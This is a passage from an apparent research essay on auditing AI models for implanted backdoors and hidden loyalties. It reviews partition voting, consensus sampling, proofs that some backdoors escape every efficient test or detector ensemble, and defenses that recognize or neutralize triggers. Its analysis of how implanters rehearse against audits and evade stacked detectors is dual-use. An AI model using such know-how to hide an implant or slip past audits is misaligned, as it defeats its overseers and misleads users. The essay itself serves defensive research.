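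Critics consider these terms much narrower than the September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the program does not meet the pledge. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This would be a serious obstacle to publishing an employee's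 tip about a colleague's tampering.

The terms give outsiders some control over the choice of tests. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run, so insiders may find it hard to predict what it will look for. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can use some of their own tools and evaluations. But they will work on OpenAI's devices and infrastructure, and the published terms contain no promise to keep the tests from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides what they can see, and Transluce calls their access "not comparable to" an employee's.

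Publishing a full account of a test also helps the next implanter practice evading it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public version. Redactions could keep a test reusable, but they could also hide evidence that the public needs to judge the result. Transluce can at least say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

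As of late November 2026, no published audit of a frontier model appears to show that the auditors kept their tests from the developer's insiders. A clean result is weaker evidence if an implanter could rehearse against the tests. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty before the audit, and that models without one always pass. If the audit misses 30% of hidden loyalties, a pass lowers the chance to 0.3%. If the implanter has rehearsed and the audit misses 95%, a pass lowers it only to 0.95%.

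## Combinations with a proven guarantee, and backdoors no efficient test can find

Experiments only show how detectors perform against attacks that someone has tried. A proof covers every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Supporters of stacking detectors can cite proofs that some combinations withstand any attacker with limited reach, while sceptics can cite proofs that some backdoors escape every practical test, however many an auditor combines.

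### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a training set into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and has the classifiers vote on every input. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the contents of a training example, determines which part the example goes into. This depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds or removes one example changes one part, one classifier and at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

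Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a picture. "Cat" gets 160 votes, "dog" gets 60, and the other 30 are scattered. At worst, each poisoned example moves one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the gap by two. The number of poisoned examples that the result is certain to survive is

⌊(160 − 60 − t) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if "cat" wins ties and 1 if "dog" does. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of labels. The answer is therefore 50 if "cat" comes first in that order and 49 if "dog" does.

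The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole method. It also holds whatever the poison looks like, so it covers the harmless-looking poison that data audits miss. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it extends to backdoors with triggers if the attack needs poisoned training data to work.

Accuracy falls because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of examples that can be added or removed while at least half of the test pictures are certain to keep their correct label.

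| Data | Classifiers | Accuracy of one | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 pictures | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 pictures | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

(The last row has no figure because the vote got fewer than half the pictures right even without an attack.)

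Handwritten digits are easy enough that a classifier can learn something from 20 examples. On the harder photographs, increasing the number of classifiers from 50 to 250 lowered both accuracy and the guarantee.

For language models the numbers are much worse. Even a unanimous vote of k models tolerates at most k/2 poisoned examples. Withstanding the 250 documents in Banerjee and Aarne's example would therefore take at least 500 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the data. For a loyalty that takes up a share p of N training examples, the developer needs k ≥ 2pN models, which leaves each model with at most

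N / k ≤ 1 / (2p)

examples. At 3.125%, the lowest share in Lamerton and Roger's experiments, that is 16 conversations per model. The formula describes the worst case, and a real vote might survive more poison than it guarantees. But the hash function also spreads poison evenly, so an implanter with that much of it would reach every part at roughly the same 3.125%.

Developers could avoid leaving each model with too little data by starting them all from a shared base model and splitting only the later training data. Levine and Feizi tried something similar, letting all the classifiers learn general features from the full set of unlabeled images. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 classifiers then kept 89% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels. The guarantee holds only if the attacker leaves the images unchanged, because every classifier learns from all of them. Similarly, an implanter who tampered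 with a shared base model could affect every model in the vote, as could one who controlled the training code or the vote count.

Voting also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Fifty models could vote on which of four bidders should win a tender, but not on a press summary, because each would write a different one. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantee somewhat by using each training example in more than one classifier. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient training method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

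### Answers that several models could have given

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine models that write text or draw pictures. Their method takes k models, of which at least s are supposed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which. On each attempt, it picks one model at random and has it produce an answer. It then works out how likely each of the k models was to produce that same answer, and accepts the answer with probability

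(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

After R rejected answers in a row, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If they would give an answer with probabilities of 8%, 10% and 12%, the two lowest average 9% and all three average 10%, so the method accepts the answer 90% of the time. If a tampered model would give an answer 30% of the time and the other two 0.1% each, the method accepts it about 1% of the time.

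Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two of the three models each produce a certain kind of sabotaged code once in a million answers, then with R = 10 the combination produces it at most once in 100,000. This bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to recognize the sabotage. An implanter would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the k models, here at least two of the three.

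How often the method abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each answer. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for R = 10. Lowering this bound to 1% takes R = 44, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times the risk of the safe models. If only one model is safe, the limit on risk still holds, but a tampered model can force the method to abstain.

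In a small test, Kalai's group used three sources of pictures, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, though a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The tampered source was deliberately simple and did not adapt.

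Long texts are a serious obstacle because two honest language models rarely both assign appreciable probability to the same long answer. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that keeps the rejected answers and sometimes returns one instead of abstaining.

The guarantee is also weak against a subtle loyalty. Suppose two honest models each recommend Norvik in 30% of close tenders and a loyal one always does. Choosing a model at random would recommend Norvik 53% of the time. Under consensus sampling, the two lowest probabilities average 30% for Norvik and 35% for its rivals (70% and 0%), so the method recommends Norvik in 30/65, or 46%, of the cases where it answers. That is closer to the honest rate but still well above it. The theorem gives no useful bound here,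 since four times a 30% risk is more than 100%. Kalai and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation, where the method suppressed long hidden messages but had little basis for suppressing messages of one or two bits, which turn up by chance in clean outputs too. They also warn that small leaks can add up over repeated use.

Both methods combine models rather than detectors, so neither raises an alarm or identifies the tampered part. They work because each poisoned example affects only one voter, or because most of the models stay clean. An ensemble of detectors doesn't limit the attacker in this way, since all its members examine the same model, which the implanter can design with all of them in mind.

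### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that detection has limits. They define a backdoored classifier as one with a secret key that lets its holder flip the classifier's answer by slightly changing the input. For example, a bank's loan classifier might reject an application but approve it once the key holder slightly changes the requested amount.

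The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which takes in nearly any test that someone could run on a large model. Formally, for every efficient test A,

| P(A flags a tampered model) − P(A flags a clean model) | ≤ δ,

where δ shrinks faster than any fixed power as the key gets longer.

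One of their theorems shows that for every procedure for training a classifier, there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by sending inputs and reading the answers. Such a tester cannot find even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

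In their other main theorem, the tester can see everything about the model, including its weights and training data. The theorem covers simpler networks with one hidden layer that computes random features of the input. Some backdoors still escape every efficient test, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of one-layer network under a different assumption.

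In both cases the tampered classifier is practically as accurate as a clean one, whereas in several of the experiments on evasion, attackers lost model quality.

### Why an ensemble is no exception

An auditor might hope that many detectors together could succeed where each one fails. Let D₁, …, Dₙ be efficient detectors, and let F be any efficient rule for combining their results. For a model M, the ensemble's verdict is

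D(M) = F( D₁(M), …, Dₙ(M) ).

The running time of the combined detector D is the sum of the individual detectors' running times plus the time to apply the rule, so D is also efficient unless the number of detectors is astronomically large. The theorems cover every efficient test, so they cover D.

The ensemble therefore flags tampered models at practically the same rate as clean ones. If an any-alarm ensemble flags 10% of clean models, it also flags about 10% of models with an undetectable backdoor. Adding detectors or lowering thresholds raises both rates together, so the auditor would do as well by flagging models at random.

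The proof covers every efficient rule for combining detectors, whether or not the detectors are independent. The auditor can take a majority vote, add up scores, or let one detector's result decide which to run next. Warren He and colleagues also treated three image detectors as one when attacking them, but they had to search for a change that worked on each picture. The proof requires no search because one way of tampering escapes all of these rules.

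Keeping tests secret doesn't help, for the same reason. The implanter doesn't need to know which tests the auditor will run, because the tampered model passes held-out tests as easily as published ones. A random draw from a large set of tests is an efficient test, so the theorems cover it too. Stacking tests therefore makes it no harder to hide a backdoor of this kind, as sceptics expect.

### How far the theorems reach

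The theorems prove that such backdoors exist, but they don't show how many implanters could build one. An ensemble can still catch implanters who use cruder methods.

Neither theorem covers most audits of language models. The theorem on behavioral tests covers any classifier, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that an auditor who examines the weights might find the backdoor. The theorem that allows for such an auditor covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features. Developers usually start a large network with random weights and then train it at length by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce errors. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could survive that training and remain undetectable to someone who sees the weights. Their theorems therefore do not prove that probes must fail on a large language model.

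They do prove that any network can be rewritten so that it gives the same answers but never changes under further gradient descent. This weakens the argument that later training might remove an implant. But developers train a model further because they want it to change, and they would presumably notice if it didn't.

The theorems do not cover records of the training process. In the result for auditors who see the weights, the training data is clean and the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm, so a data audit finds nothing. The trainer tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test can tell these from genuine ones, so even a full list of them would not help an auditor, though evidence of where they came from would. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe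 as long as at least one server is honest.

The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the algorithm correctly, which takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This works when a client hires someone only to run a known algorithm, but it is much harder when the trainer also designs the algorithm, as AI developers do.

The tests in the theorems receive a model and perhaps its training data, but no access logs, code changes or employees' chat histories. An ensemble that also examines these records may find traces left by someone who replaced a random number generator. For defense in depth, this is a reason to monitor the training process rather than add another test of the finished model.

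The theorems concern backdoors whose owner holds a secret key and whose activating inputs are extremely rare among ordinary ones. They therefore fit a hidden loyalty triggered by a long random password better than a standing loyalty, which acts on ordinary inputs that an auditor can also produce.

Suppose a clean model recommends Norvik in 30% of close tenders and a loyal one in 35%. An auditor who knows the clean rate needs about 950 test tenders to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If the loyal model's rate is only 32.5%, the auditor needs about 3,700. Both tests are efficient, so both loyalties are detectable in the sense of the theorems. In practice, the auditor must also think of testing for Norvik and have a clean model for comparison, and may not meet either condition.

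A narrow loyalty with an activation condition falls between these cases. Lamerton and Roger's condition, a user with extreme views and a chance to help one politician, can be stated in a sentence that an auditor might guess, whereas nobody could guess a long random key. The theorems therefore don't show that narrow loyalties are undetectable, even though the behavioral tests in that experiment missed them.

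### Recognizing a backdoor when someone uses it

It can be impossible to flag a tampered model in advance, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender could recognize the input that activates a backdoor when it arrives. In the game they study, an attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a clean model and the distribution of inputs it will receive. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a tampered model that differs from the clean one on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender gets either the clean model with a random input or the tampered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

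If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of being right is

max( ½, 1 − c·V·ε ),

where c stays within fixed limits. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model giving every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender is nearly certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1/V. With V = 1,000, for instance, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a thousand.

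The method behind this result is an ensemble. The defender runs the suspect model on many small random sets of inputs and trains a new model on each set, using the suspect model's answers. The sets are small enough that most contain no input on which the tampering shows. The new models vote on the suspicious input, and the defender raises an alarm if the majority answer differs from the suspect model's. So one kind of combined detector has a proven guarantee against an attacker who knows the method. As in partition voting, it works because the tampering affects only a few of the voters.

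The general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defense is possible whenever the class of models is efficiently learnable from examples. They also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient defense is impossible for the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate size. Neural networks can compute whatever such circuits compute, so this second result is discouraging for large models, although ordinary training is unlikely to produce the models in the proof.

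The outlook is better for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to flag an input that takes an unusually long path through the tree, which takes no longer than running the tree once. This defense relies on how the model reaches its answer, as a probe is meant to, and Christiano and colleagues hope researchers will find similar defenses for other models.

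Two differences make it hard to apply these results to hidden loyalties. First, the guarantees require a random trigger, whereas an implanter chooses the activation condition. Christiano and colleagues note that if attackers could choose the trigger, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. The second difference may help a real defender, who might see how the model was made, whereas the defender in the game sees only the model. In the proof for circuits, one piece of information from the construction would expose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore think access to the whole training process might make detection possible, but they have in mind models that become deceptive through ordinary training, where nobody has falsified the records.

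### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed doing this with randomized smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input to cancel the effect of any small change. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it.

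Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another weakness of adding noise. A malicious trainer can make a model give wrong answers for everything near a chosen input, including its noisy copies. They instead query the model on random inputs elsewhere and calculate the answer from its outputs.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. Each of the three steps goes wrong about 15% of the time, so the final result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user never needs to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

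For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a similar approach works when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender then gets essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor. These assumptions concern only the correct answers, so they hold no matter how someone has tampered with the model.

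One of their examples is close to a hidden loyalty. A tax authority buys a model that screens filings for fraud, but the model always approves filings from people on a secret list the supplier gave it. If the correct answers followed a simple formula, the authority could calculate the correct answer for a favored person's filing from the model's answers on other, random filings, which the favoritism doesn't affect. Neither advice on a transport tender nor a press summary follows a known formula of that kind, so the method cannot yet remove a loyalty to Norvik.
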